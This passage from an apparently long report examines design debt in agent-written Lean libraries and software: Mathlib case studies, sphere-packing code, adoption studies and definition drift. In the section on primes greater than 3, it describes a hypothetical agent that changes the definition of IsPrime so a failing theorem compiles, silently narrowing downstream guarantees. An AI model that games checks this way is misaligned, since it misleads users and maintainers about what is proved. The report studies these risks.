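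A single keyword can make a correct definition hard to build on. The agent defined a height for irreducible closed sets as Mathlib's existing notion of height, but declared it with `def` instead of `abbrev`, which would have made the new name a transparent abbreviation. As a result, none of Mathlib's theorems about height applied directly, and the agent had to unfold the definition each time it used one.

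These definitions help the agent when it writes them, because a named object is easier to handle in the next step of a proof. But other people later find dozens of public definitions in the library and can't tell what they are for.

### What the review changed

The second review found large improvements in some respects and almost none in others:

| Aspect | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
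| Files | Confusing names and organization | Fixed |
| Definitions | Dozens, often unnecessary or too specific | No noticeable improvement |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | All requested changes made |
| Interface | Proofs unfolded definitions repeatedly | Later files cleaner, interface itself bloated |
| Proofs | Long and hard to follow | Better but uneven |

The agent handled the requested generalizations well. For example, some theorems covered only short exact sequences (a standard way of relating three sheaves) that came from one particular construction, although they were true for every short exact sequence. The agent removed this restriction. Elsewhere, it had set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" after noticing that this was all its proof needed. It went back and proved the equalities, even where this required changes across many files.

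But the review also asked the agent to look for similar cases by itself. Apart from a few artificial changes, it found none.

The work on cohomology was a partial success. When the project began, Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no lemmas for using it, so the agent had unfolded the definition wherever it needed a fact. After the reviewer asked for a proper interface, the agent collected the cohomology lemmas in one file, and the proofs in later files became much cleaner. However, it added a lemma whenever some proof needed one, and most were useful only for that proof. The file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a few basic properties from which the rest follow. The agent did better with Krull dimension, a much simpler notion, and Ilin and Nugent take this as a sign that it can design well when the instructions are specific enough.

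They attribute this pattern to the successful items having a clear end point. An agent can check that an old name no longer appears anywhere or that a theorem now has the weaker hypothesis, but it has no such test for a good interface, because a good interface includes lemmas that nobody has needed yet.

Mechanical targets helped when meeting them also improved the design. Lean limits how much computation each declaration can use, and the agent's proofs about cohomology kept exceeding the limit. At first the agent raised it, sometimes from the default 200,000 units to 12.8 million. One of the authors then told it to make everything compile under the default. Removing the higher limits increased the number of unfinished proofs from 3 to 24, and the agent recovered partly by splitting long proofs into named lemmas, which also makes them easier to maintain. A later target of reducing the number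 of lines led the agent to find redundancy but didn't improve the definitions, since a short definition can be as narrow as a long one.

### How far the case study goes

Ilin and Nugent present their claim as modest, and the study covers a single theorem. The reviewer was also an author and knew which version was which, and no second expert rated the definitions independently. The study also had no human comparison. An experienced Lean user who wanted only to finish this proof might also have written many narrow definitions, so we can't tell from the count of one in 62 how much worse the agent is than such a user. The agents dated from spring 2026 and worked without an elaborate supporting system, so newer ones may do better.

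However, Ilin and Nugent published both reviews with the code, so others can check the judgments. Several of the examples hardly depend on taste. For example, two of the agent's definitions were essentially the same under different names, and another saved one character of typing.

Searching a library doesn't remove the work of transferring results between structures. An agent that finds a lemma about abelian groups and needs it for rings still has to prove it again. This limits a more basic objection, that the standard may be out of date. Mathlib needs a small set of well-chosen definitions because people have to find their way around it, and clutter matters less if most future users are agents that can search millions of lines. Ilin and Nugent accept part of this objection and say that an excess of specific lemmas can still be useful in a large repository of generated results.

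### The sphere-packing rewrite

A second project, in another area of mathematics, ran into similar problems with a different agent. The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal balls can fill space without overlapping. Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional case in 2016. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize her proof in Lean. Nobody doubted the theorem, and the project aimed to produce a readable, reusable proof and material others could build on.

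The people on the project therefore defined a sphere packing by its set of centers and a minimum distance between them, and derived the balls and the density from these. They defined a periodic packing, one that repeats in a regular pattern, as a packing with some extra data, so a general fact about packings can be used directly for periodic ones.

In February 2026 Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., used this code and the project's detailed written plan to complete the proof. The work took five days and increased the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. The maintainers checked that Gauss had not changed their definitions and that the proof relied only on Lean's standard axioms, so the theorem itself was sound.

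The intermediate code was less satisfactory. Hariharan and colleagues describe many small auxiliary definitions, with little or no interface, that a person would usually have written directly into the proofs. Gauss also repeated the same patterns instead of turning them into shared lemmas. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of results already in Mathlib. A further pass reduced the code to 60,000 lines, which Hariharan and colleagues report was harder than generating the proof. One of them works at Math, Inc., so the criticism comes partly from inside the company.

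Loeffler (2026) was less critical. In his April slides, *Formalizing modular forms*, he called the quality of the shortened code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". He has contributed much of Mathlib's material on modular forms, the functions that Viazovska's proof relies on.

The project's maintainers and Math, Inc. at first planned to repair the code. In *The Sphere Packing Project*, a March post on the Lean community's blog, the maintainers wrote that they would refactor and generalize it until it was ready to merge, and they asked for volunteers. Math, Inc. promised in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) to help keep it usable. The company had already used Gauss to refactor its own sphere-packing code, cutting it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

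By October the team had found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than it was worth, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). The team threw the code away and started again, still with a lot of help from AI.

This account is brief, gives no figures for the time spent on either approach, and comes from critics of Math, Inc., who accuse the company of trying to hijack the project. But Jeremy Avigad, who supervises Hariharan's doctorate, is in a good position to know, and the account agrees with what the project's paper had reported in the spring. Since the team kept using AI for the new version, the trouble seems to have come more from design choices that the agent made alone than from AI-written proofs.

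Whether the discarded code was a failure depends on its purpose. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, distinguish verifying one result from building a reusable library, where code quality matters far more. Gauss's proof did verify the result. Avigad and colleagues similarly call Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem impressive but probably of little lasting value.

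### Axiom's Stacks library

Axiom makes a much stronger claim for its version of the Stacks Project, calling it the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. The company acknowledges that code on this scale needs clean abstractions, stable interfaces and components that fit together, and says it used coordinated agents for this reason.

There is reason to expect better definitions here than in the vanishing-theorem project. There, Claude Code was following a single proof and had no reason to make its definitions useful to anyone else. Mathematicians have spent two decades organizing the Stacks Project so that later chapters can rely on earlier ones. If an agent defines something too narrowly in an early chapter, another agent is likely to run into the problem in a later one. Each item in the text also has a permanent four-character tag, which the Lean code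 includes, so users can look up the mathematics behind a declaration.

Following a textbook closely can also produce duplication. The Stacks Project has one chapter on the cohomology of sheaves on topological spaces and another on cohomology on sites. Readers move easily between the two, but in Lean someone has to derive one from the other or prove that they agree. Otherwise, users face the same transport problem as with the finitely generated subsheaves.

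Axiom is more cautious on its library site than in the announcement. It divides the code into two parts, `StacksCore` and `StacksFrontier`. A person has checked everything in `StacksCore` against the original text and brought it up to Mathlib's standards. `StacksFrontier` contains code by AI agents that has not yet had this review. Lean checks the proofs in both, but by Axiom's own description only `StacksCore` has passed the kind of human review that exposed the 61 poor definitions. Axiom invites outside contributors to help move code from `StacksFrontier` to `StacksCore`, and hopes eventually to add as much of the library to Mathlib as is reasonable.

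So far there is only Axiom's word that the library is reusable. Some of the people best qualified to assess this are now involved in the project. Nugent is one of the library's four maintainers, and Axiom lists Ilin, Hariharan and Bhavik Mehta, another author of the sphere-packing paper, as contributors. Their involvement may well improve the design, but it means they can't judge it independently. A better test would be for unrelated projects to import the library and record how often they can use its definitions without changing them.

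### Redesigning Mathlib's own definitions

Human experts also make design choices that later cause problems. Two of the largest redesigns in Mathlib concern type classes. A type class defines a structure, such as a group, that Lean can look up automatically. When someone applies a theorem about groups to the integers, Lean searches the library for a proof that the integers form a group. These searches happen constantly, so their speed affects everything that uses the library.

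Mathlib used to combine algebra and order in single type classes. One of them, `OrderedCommMonoid`, described a set with a commutative operation, an identity element and a compatible ordering. Combining 10 kinds of algebraic structure with 3 kinds of order in this way can require 30 classes, while defining them separately requires only 13, plus some conditions that link an operation to an order.

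The extra classes slowed Lean down even in theorems that had nothing to do with order. When Lean looked for a commutative operation, it searched the algebraic classes and then the combined ones. Failed searches caused the most delay, because a search fails only after Lean has tried every possibility, and many tactics rely on a quick failure before they try something else.

Yuyang Zhao's redesign replaced the assumption `[OrderedCommMonoid M]` with `[CommMonoid M]`, `[PartialOrder M]` and `[IsOrderedMonoid M]`. The last of these means that the operation respects the order. Authors have to write more, but Lean now does three small searches instead of one large one and can stop as soon as one fails. According to Baanen and colleagues, time spent on these searches fell by 20%, and Mathlib as a whole compiled 6% faster.

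The second redesign involved morphisms, which are functions that preserve some structure. A morphism in Mathlib consists of a function and a proof that it preserves the structure, so Lean has to extract the function to interpret f(x). It did this through a general class called `FunLike`, which every class of morphisms extended. If someone tried to apply an object that was not a function, Lean searched all the classes of morphisms before reporting failure. Many of these classes refer to algebraic structures, so Lean searched the algebraic classes too.

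Anne Baanen removed the link, so each class of morphisms now takes `FunLike` as a separate assumption. The searches became 33% faster, and building Mathlib took 19% fewer processor instructions. These figures don't include the work of rewriting the library and updating the projects that depended on the old classes.

Mathlib's maintainers could see this debt because it slowed down every build, and they benchmark each change to the library. But an overly narrow definition of a subsheaf compiles quickly and causes no trouble until someone needs the general version. By then, many other results may depend on the narrow one.

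## Technical debt in agent-written software

Ordinary software contains far more agent-written code than formal mathematics does, so researchers can compare thousands of projects instead of reading one proof closely. Much of their work uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. According to *VeeReview* (2026), AIDev covers 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories, each holding a project's files and their history.

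### A duplicated helper function

Suppose several online shops use the same billing package, which has a function that converts a price to cents. An agent that is adding refunds to the package overlooks this function and writes its own:

```
# payments.py (already in the package)
def to_cents(price):
    return int(price * 100)

# refunds.py (added by the agent)
def amount_in_cents(amount):
    return int(100 * amount)
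```

The two functions always agree. For example, both convert 5.00 to 500, and the agent's tests pass. But they share a bug. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 19.99 × 100 comes out just below 1999, and `int` then drops the fraction, leaving 1998. Customers pay 19.98 for a 19.99 item and get 19.98 back if they return it.

Months later, a maintainer notices the missing cents and replaces `int` with `round` in `to_cents`. The shops now charge 19.99 but still refund 19.98. The tests still pass, because the agent tested its function only on whole amounts. Someone has to trace customers' complaints to a function that the maintainer didn't know about, repair it and look for more copies. If the agent had called `to_cents`, the first repair would have fixed both charges and refunds.

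How hard the copy is to remove also depends on whether other projects can use it. If `amount_in_cents` is internal to the package, the maintainer can delete it and call `to_cents` instead. If it is part of the interface, deleting it would break the code of any shop that already calls it.

### What measures of debt miss

Researchers can't observe future maintenance work, so they look for signs of it in the code and its history. Most of these signs wouldn't reveal `amount_in_cents`.

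Static analyzers, like linters, warn about suspicious patterns in code, such as unused variables, without running it. Some warnings are false alarms, so *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats the total number of warnings as an estimate of how many potential problems someone would have to review. Cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow. The score rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones, but neither cents function has any.

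Analyzers also check for duplicated text. SonarQube, which He and colleagues used, usually reports a block only if at least 10 consecutive statements or 100 consecutive tokens (words and symbols) match. The agent's function is much shorter.

Other measures rely on a project's history, such as churn (how much code is later edited) and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). People may edit code often because it is bad or because it is important. Nobody edited `amount_in_cents` for months, so a study that measured quality by churn would classify it as good code.

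Programmers also flag some debt with TODO or FIXME comments, but only when they know about it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found fewer of these markers, and fewer overlong lines, in code by OpenAI's Codex agent than in code by people. The lower number of markers could mean that Codex left less debt or that it flagged less of it.

### Before and after adopting an agent

The strongest evidence on whole projects comes from He and colleagues' study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They found 806 repositories with Cursor configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They matched these with 1,380 repositories that had never adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar recent activity.

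They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same months. If warnings rise by 40% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 10% in similar projects that don't, only the extra 30 percentage points count as an effect of Cursor. This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor. Statistical tests found no significant difference between their trends in the months before adoption.

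*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies nearly the same method to agents that write whole pull requests. It separates 401 repositories with no sign of earlier AI editor use from 117 where developers had already used an AI editor. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
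|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |

The speed gains from Cursor were short-lived, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

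He et al. also found that projects with more warnings or higher complexity added less code the following month. But complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the initial gain, so debt can explain only part of the slowdown. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

Some of the additional warnings reflect additional code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

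The Cursor estimates are more reliable than those for autonomous agents. Agarwal and colleagues report some significant differences in warnings and complexity between adopters and controls before adoption. In repositories that had already used an AI editor, complexity was higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all the difference. That group also had only 73 controls.

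*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no broad decline in code quality after AI adoption. It looks for a break in each repository's own trend, which makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. It also uses different measures, namely bug fixes, testing and continuous integration results. Code can become more complex without failing more builds, so both findings may be correct.

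The averages also hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the repositories that had not previously used AI editors. Complexity rose by 53% where the team had committed no instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, and by 27% where it had. Teams that write such instructions may also be more careful in general, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

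All these figures cover whole repositories, so they don't separate shared interfaces from application code. A confusing function that a hundred projects call counts the same as an equally confusing script that one person runs.

In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) come closer to measuring design by looking for architectural smells, which are signs of poor large-scale structure, in 151 Java repositories, 74 of which used agents. They warn that smell density, the number of smells relative to the size of the codebase, can be misleading when agents also add a lot of code. If a codebase grows by 50% and its smells by 20%, the density falls by 20% even though there are more problems to fix.

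### What merge rates measure

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular repositories, of which maintainers merged 61%. Kraishan's counts imply that maintainers merged about 83% of pull requests from Codex, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub Copilot, compared with 76% from people. But people choose which agent to use for each task, so these rates don't show which agent writes the best code.

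Many rejections have little to do with code quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected agent pull requests by hand. The reasons include logical errors and failed builds, as well as features nobody wanted and work someone else had already submitted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. It also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterward.

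One experiment tested more directly whether code that passes its tests is good enough to merge. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python packages, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for real past issues in these projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They did not know which patches were AI-written, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

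Their reasons ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code and failure to fix the original problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so the result may understate what current agents can do. The experiment is still more relevant to libraries than most of the evidence, because all three projects are packages that others build on. However, the human-written patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so it is better evidence about small repairs than about new interfaces.

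### What happens to merged code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analyzers on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits labeled as the work of an AI tool. About 9% of the commits introduced problems, 484,366 in total. Of these problems, 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but added more correctness and security problems than they fixed. About 23% of the tracked problems were still present in the latest version of the code.

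The small net reduction in smells and the rise in warnings after Cursor adoption don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues counted only labeled commits and had no human comparison group, so they can't tell what would have happened without AI. He and colleagues' design is stronger for that question, but Liu and colleagues' data are more useful for identifying the kinds of problems AI tools introduce.

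Kraishan compared agents with people and found little sign that agent code needed extra maintenance within 90 days of a merge. Reverts followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan also concluded that no agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code.

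These measures are rough. Dividing by the number of changed lines favors large pull requests, and Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses rewrites that the commit messages don't describe as reverts, and it could also count the revert of an unrelated change to the same file.

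Other researchers have measured how long agent-written lines last before someone changes them, with conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigated why by analyzing 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and what counts as a change.

The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people or agents changed Devin's lines sooner than human-written ones. But a single cleanup can change thousands of lines at once, so those lines are not independent evidence. When they accounted for this dependence within each repository, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons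 within the same repository found no difference.

Code from human-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was better. A line can last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed that it duplicates another one.

### Duplication and reuse

Neither adoption study found a significant increase in duplicated lines. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked instead for functions that do the same thing with different code. They used a model that represents each function as a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behavior should have similar lists. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every existing one and recorded the highest similarity.

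In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. These scores are not percentages of duplicated code, and a pull request with more new functions has more chances to produce a high score. The result is suggestive, since the study covers only one repository, but it is compatible with the adoption studies because SonarQube detects only long stretches of matching text.

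Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested reuse in a controlled setting. They built 75 sequences of five programming tasks on five established Python libraries. The tasks depended on internal library functions rather than on the documented public interface. For each task, the researchers checked whether the agent called the same existing functions as a reference solution. They tested four language models, each with two sets of tools.

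The agents read 84% of the relevant library functions in the first task but only 35% in the last. They nearly always read the functions they had written in earlier tasks, but the share of these they reused fell from 84% in the second task to 69% in the fifth. The share of tests passed barely changed, while the share of sequences with at least one function that repeated most of the logic of an existing one rose from 14% after the first task to 51% by the end.

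A sequence counts as duplicated after a single case, so this percentage can only rise. The study also has no human comparison. But its duplicate check covers only functions that call at least three others, so it would miss a function as small as `amount_in_cents`.

Ma and colleagues then varied what they told one of the models about its earlier work. The model reused 30% of its own functions when given no information and 29% when given the full source code. Giving it a short list of the functions' names, inputs and behavior raised reuse to 68%, though the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the increase. With the list, however, the model read less of the library's original code.

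Reviewers could also point out an existing function that the code could have reused, but they don't seem to do so much more often for agents than for people. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The rate was not clearly different for human pull requests in the same repositories. Either agents don't miss many more opportunities for reuse than people do, or reviewers often overlook the missed opportunities.

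### What carries over to formal libraries

Lean prevents some of these problems because it does not compile a file with an undefined name. Of the 28,931 correctness problems that Liu and colleagues found, 82% were undefined variables or references. Python reports such an error only when the affected line runs. For example, Devin added a call to Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, that used an undefined variable, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

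Duplicate theorems are also less of a problem than duplicate functions. When a function is duplicated, someone may fix a bug in one copy and miss it in the other. Duplicate theorems add clutter but avoid this risk, because the kernel has checked both proofs.

Duplicate definitions can diverge, as the two cents functions did. In Lean, a programmer can guard against this by proving that the definitions agree, as `evenNat_iff` does for the two versions of "even". If someone later changes one definition so that the two no longer agree, the theorem stops compiling. A test that compares `to_cents` with `amount_in_cents` would cover only the prices the programmer thought to include. Even in Lean, someone still has to notice the duplicate and prove the theorem.

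The percentages for warnings and complexity don't apply to formal libraries. They come from code in ordinary programming languages, and counting branches and loops is almost no help in judging whether a mathematical definition is too narrow.

The tendency to write new code instead of reusing old code probably carries over to formal libraries, since Ilin and Nugent's agent also duplicated definitions that Mathlib already had. Checking only that a proof compiles or a test passes gives an agent no reason to look for an existing definition first. Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that giving agents a short catalogue of a library's contents could help. But a full catalogue of Mathlib would be very long, so someone would first have to work out which definitions are relevant to the task.

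## How the meaning of a library changes over time

A definition that was right when it entered a library can cause problems later, because people and agents keep editing the library. Editing a definition can change the meaning of a theorem that depends on it, even if the theorem's text stays the same.

### Primes greater than 3

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3" (the earlier `IsPrime` wrongly included 1). The library can contain a valid proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusts the name will conclude that this holds for all primes, but it fails for 2 and 3.

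In Guu's example the restriction is there from the start. An edit could also introduce it. Suppose `IsPrime` first has its usual meaning:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := Nat.Prime p
theorem IsPrime.prime {p : ℕ} (h : IsPrime p) : Nat.Prime p := h
theorem isPrime_two : IsPrime 2 := Nat.prime_two
theorem IsPrime.odd {p : ℕ} (h : IsPrime p) (h2 : p ≠ 2) : Odd p :=
  h.prime.odd_of_ne_two h2
```

An agent now tries to prove the theorem about remainders and fails, because of 2 and 3. It should add "p > 3" as a condition of that theorem. Instead, it adds the condition to the definition:

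```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := Nat.Prime p ∧ 3 < p
```

The theorem about remainders can now be proved. `IsPrime.prime` stops compiling, but the agent can fix it by changing the proof from `h` to `h.1`, which picks out the first half of the new condition. `IsPrime.odd` compiles without any edit because it uses the definition only through `IsPrime.prime`. However, `IsPrime.odd` now covers fewer numbers, and its condition that p is not 2 is no longer necessary.

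Only `isPrime_two` cannot be repaired, because it is now false. The agent has to delete it, which a reviewer may notice. If the library had never included that theorem, the reviewer would see one changed definition, a two-character repair and a new theorem with a valid proof.

Lean remains consistent. Nobody can apply the new theorem to 2, because that would require a proof of `IsPrime 2`. The damage occurs when people read the statements. Suppose another project has proved a program correct for every p that satisfies `IsPrime`. After the project's next update, its guarantee no longer covers 2 and 3, and it may not get an error message.

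### Why a review does not cover the next version

Guu ran into this problem in practice while formalizing a form of the moonshine conjecture, which links the Monster, the largest sporadic group, to the j-function from the theory of elliptic curves. The theorem states that the symmetry group of an algebraic object called V♮ is the Monster and that a series recording the sizes of V♮'s parts equals j(τ) − 744.

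The Lean statement takes only a few lines, but its terms come from two large repositories. V♮ and the j-function come from a repository on vertex operator algebras, of which V♮ is one. The Monster comes from Axiom's code for the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's code used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu first had to migrate the vertex operator algebra repository to those versions.

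The two repositories also had Lean versions of the Griess algebra, an object closely tied to the Monster, that used different coordinates and bases. Guu had to construct a translation between them, prove that it preserved the algebra's product and bilinear form, and then transfer another result.

Someone who reviewed the definitions of V♮ before the migration would not have reviewed the code the final theorem uses. The theorem depends on Guu's own fixed copy of the repository. Lean can check the proof against this copy, but someone still has to maintain it and bring in later corrections.

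When a library releases a new version, the maintainers of each project that depends on it must decide whether to upgrade. If they upgrade, they have to repair broken proofs and check that the changed definitions still mean what their theorems need. If they stay on the old version, they keep the definitions they reviewed but miss corrections, and upgrading gets harder the longer they wait.

Guu offers no technical remedy, arguing instead that trusted maintainers have to review each change, explain its mathematical consequences and take responsibility for the versions they support. When they correct an error, they should tell users which results it affects.

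The paper describes one project and doesn't measure how often updates change meanings. It may also understate the value of partial protections, such as the theorem `evenNat_iff`, which ties a definition to a trusted one. But an object like V♮ may have no second definition that people already trust.

### Two definitions of one notion

When two authors define the same notion differently, a library can end up with two equivalent definitions that are not interchangeable, as with `EvenNat` and Mathlib's `Even`.

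While using AI agents to formalize parts of the classification of finite simple groups from 15 books and papers, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, found that two of the books define a "type I maximal subgroup" differently. Both definitions involve complements of a subgroup H, which are subgroups that together with H make up the whole group and overlap H only in the identity. One definition requires every complement to have a certain property, and the other requires this of only one.

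The two definitions are equivalent because a classical theorem shows that all the complements are conjugate, so they share the property. Lean can't prove this just by unfolding the definitions, so the agents had to prove a lemma connecting them. An earlier formalization, written by people in the proof assistant Rocq, avoided the problem by using the second definition throughout.

A second case was only half resolved. A Suzuki 2-group comes with a group that acts on its elements of order 2. One source requires that, for any two of these elements, exactly one member of the acting group takes the first to the second, while another source requires at least one. The first condition implies the second, so results proved under the second also apply under the first. The converse is a substantial theorem that the agents had not formalized. Results in this library therefore transfer only one way, although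 a reader who knows that the definitions are equivalent would expect them to transfer both ways.

Nie and colleagues guard against drift by freezing approved work. Once a definition passes review, agents can't edit it, and they can replace the proof of an approved theorem but not its statement. One agent may make authorized exceptions to resolve conflicts, and all other work pauses while it does so.

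This agent modified 284 of the 10,417 declarations (2.7%) in the parts of the project that it touched. Three sections of one book accounted for 219 of these changes. Within that part of the book, the share of modified declarations in a section correlated more strongly with the number of references to other sections (0.86) than with section size (0.61). This suggests that conflicts arise mainly where a section refers to material that was written separately. The 2.7% includes changes to proofs, and one conflict can require many edits, so it isn't a drift rate.

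Freezing approved definitions can also add to the duplication, because an agent that can't change a definition that is too narrow may write another one beside it.

### Stray assumptions and shifting names

A theorem can also change when someone edits the text around it, as with the missing end of a section mentioned earlier. Suppose a contributor moves a block of theorems about finite groups into another file. The block starts by declaring a group G and assuming that it is finite, but the contributor forgets the line that ends the section. Later theorems that use this G now assume finiteness too, although the word "finite" appears nowhere in their text. Someone who works only with finite groups will never notice, but anyone who tries to apply one of these later theorems to the integers will get a puzzling error.

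Mathlib's linter for this mistake, `missingEnd`, checks only that each section has a closing line, not that the line is in the right place.

What a name refers to can change in a similar way. *New name conflict with mathlib* (Chou, January 2026) describes a proof in a proposed change to CSLib that stopped working after an update. The proof used the name `IsRegular.mul` to cite a CSLib theorem about regular languages, which are sets of strings that simple automata can recognize. After the update, the name referred to a Mathlib theorem about regular elements in algebra. The Mathlib theorem had existed since 2024, but the update had made its file an indirect import.

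Adding the prefix `Language.` fixed the proof. In this case, the two theorems were too different for Lean to use one in place of the other. If an update swaps in a theorem or definition that is closer to the original, the code may still compile.

### How Mathlib announces changes

Mathlib's contributors rename things constantly. In a discussion that Kudryashov (2023) started, Ruben Van de Velde called the willingness to change even central parts of Mathlib one of its great advantages, while acknowledging the cost to downstream projects. The deprecation system is meant to reduce this cost. Under the Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines*, a contributor who renames a theorem keeps the old name as an alias and marks it with the date:

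```
theorem new_name : ... := ...
@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")] alias old_name := new_name
```

Downstream code that uses the old name still compiles, but its author sees a warning that gives the new name. If there is no direct replacement, the contributor keeps the old declaration and attaches a message explaining what to use instead. After six months, anyone may propose deleting the old declaration.

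Files need a different method because Lean reads a file's imports before it runs any linter, so a missing file would stop the build before a warning could appear. Baanen and colleagues explain that Mathlib therefore keeps a file under the old name to import the replacements, and that a linter suggests importing those directly. A script also lists the lemmas renamed in each pull request, so reviewers can check for missing deprecation markers.

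The six-month grace period was a compromise. When Rothgang (2024) proposed a formal rule in *Deprecation policy*, suggestions ranged from one stable release to a year. Damiano Testa wanted at least nine months because people who teach Lean courses often update their material only once a year. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) presents prototype tools that automatically apply the new names to downstream code.

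The system works less well when a contributor reuses an old name. In *Deprecation & recycling lemma names*, Kudryashov (2024) wanted to rename lemma A to B and lemma A′ to A. A contributor can't put a deprecation warning on A, because it is now the correct name of another lemma, so code that used the old A gets the new one without notice. The guidelines discourage such renames but allow them, and require no marker on the reused name. A safer method is to rename A, wait for the deprecation period to end and then reuse the name. In the same discussion, Kim Morrison suggested that Mathlib could eventually supply instructions that each downstream project runs when it updates.

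Deprecation applies to names, so if a contributor adds the condition "greater than 3" to the definition of `IsPrime` and keeps the name, there is nothing to deprecate and downstream users get no warning.

### How Tau Ceti follows Mathlib

Tau Ceti, the AI-written library built on Mathlib, updates far more often than most projects. According to Tau Ceti's documentation, a program checks every hour for the newest version of Mathlib that has built successfully. It opens one pull request to move Tau Ceti to that version, and AI workers repair whatever breaks. The target stays fixed while they work, even if newer versions of Mathlib appear. The change must pass the full build, a check for unexpected axioms, and review before it enters the library. The program then picks a new target.

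Tau Ceti also defers to Mathlib's design decisions. If Mathlib adds a notion that Tau Ceti already has, contributors can label a pull request that adopts Mathlib's version. This helps remove duplicates but changes Tau Ceti's own interface, which affects other projects. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, the Lean package index, lists nine packages that depend on the library. Tau Ceti tells users to stay on tagged versions, which have passed a security audit, instead of following every change.

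Frequent updates keep each batch of Mathlib changes small, which should make problems easier to trace. But if a Mathlib definition changes and no proof in Tau Ceti breaks, the affected Tau Ceti files don't appear in the pull request. An AI reviewer would have to read the Mathlib changes to discover that a Tau Ceti theorem now means something different.

### Breaking changes in software packages

Software developers have studied the same problem for longer. They call a change to a library "breaking" if it makes existing client code fail. Many package maintainers use semantic versioning to warn about such changes. In version 2.4.1, for example, 2 is the major number, 4 the minor number and 1 the patch number. Only an increase in the major number is supposed to signal a breaking change.

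In practice, version numbers are unreliable. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies and found that minor and patch releases routinely break client code. Many of the breaks come from indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own dependencies use, which the project's developers may not know they rely on. Many developers respond by putting off upgrades, as Guu fears formal projects will. Chen and colleagues also found that maintenance and design improvements cause more breaking changes than new features do.

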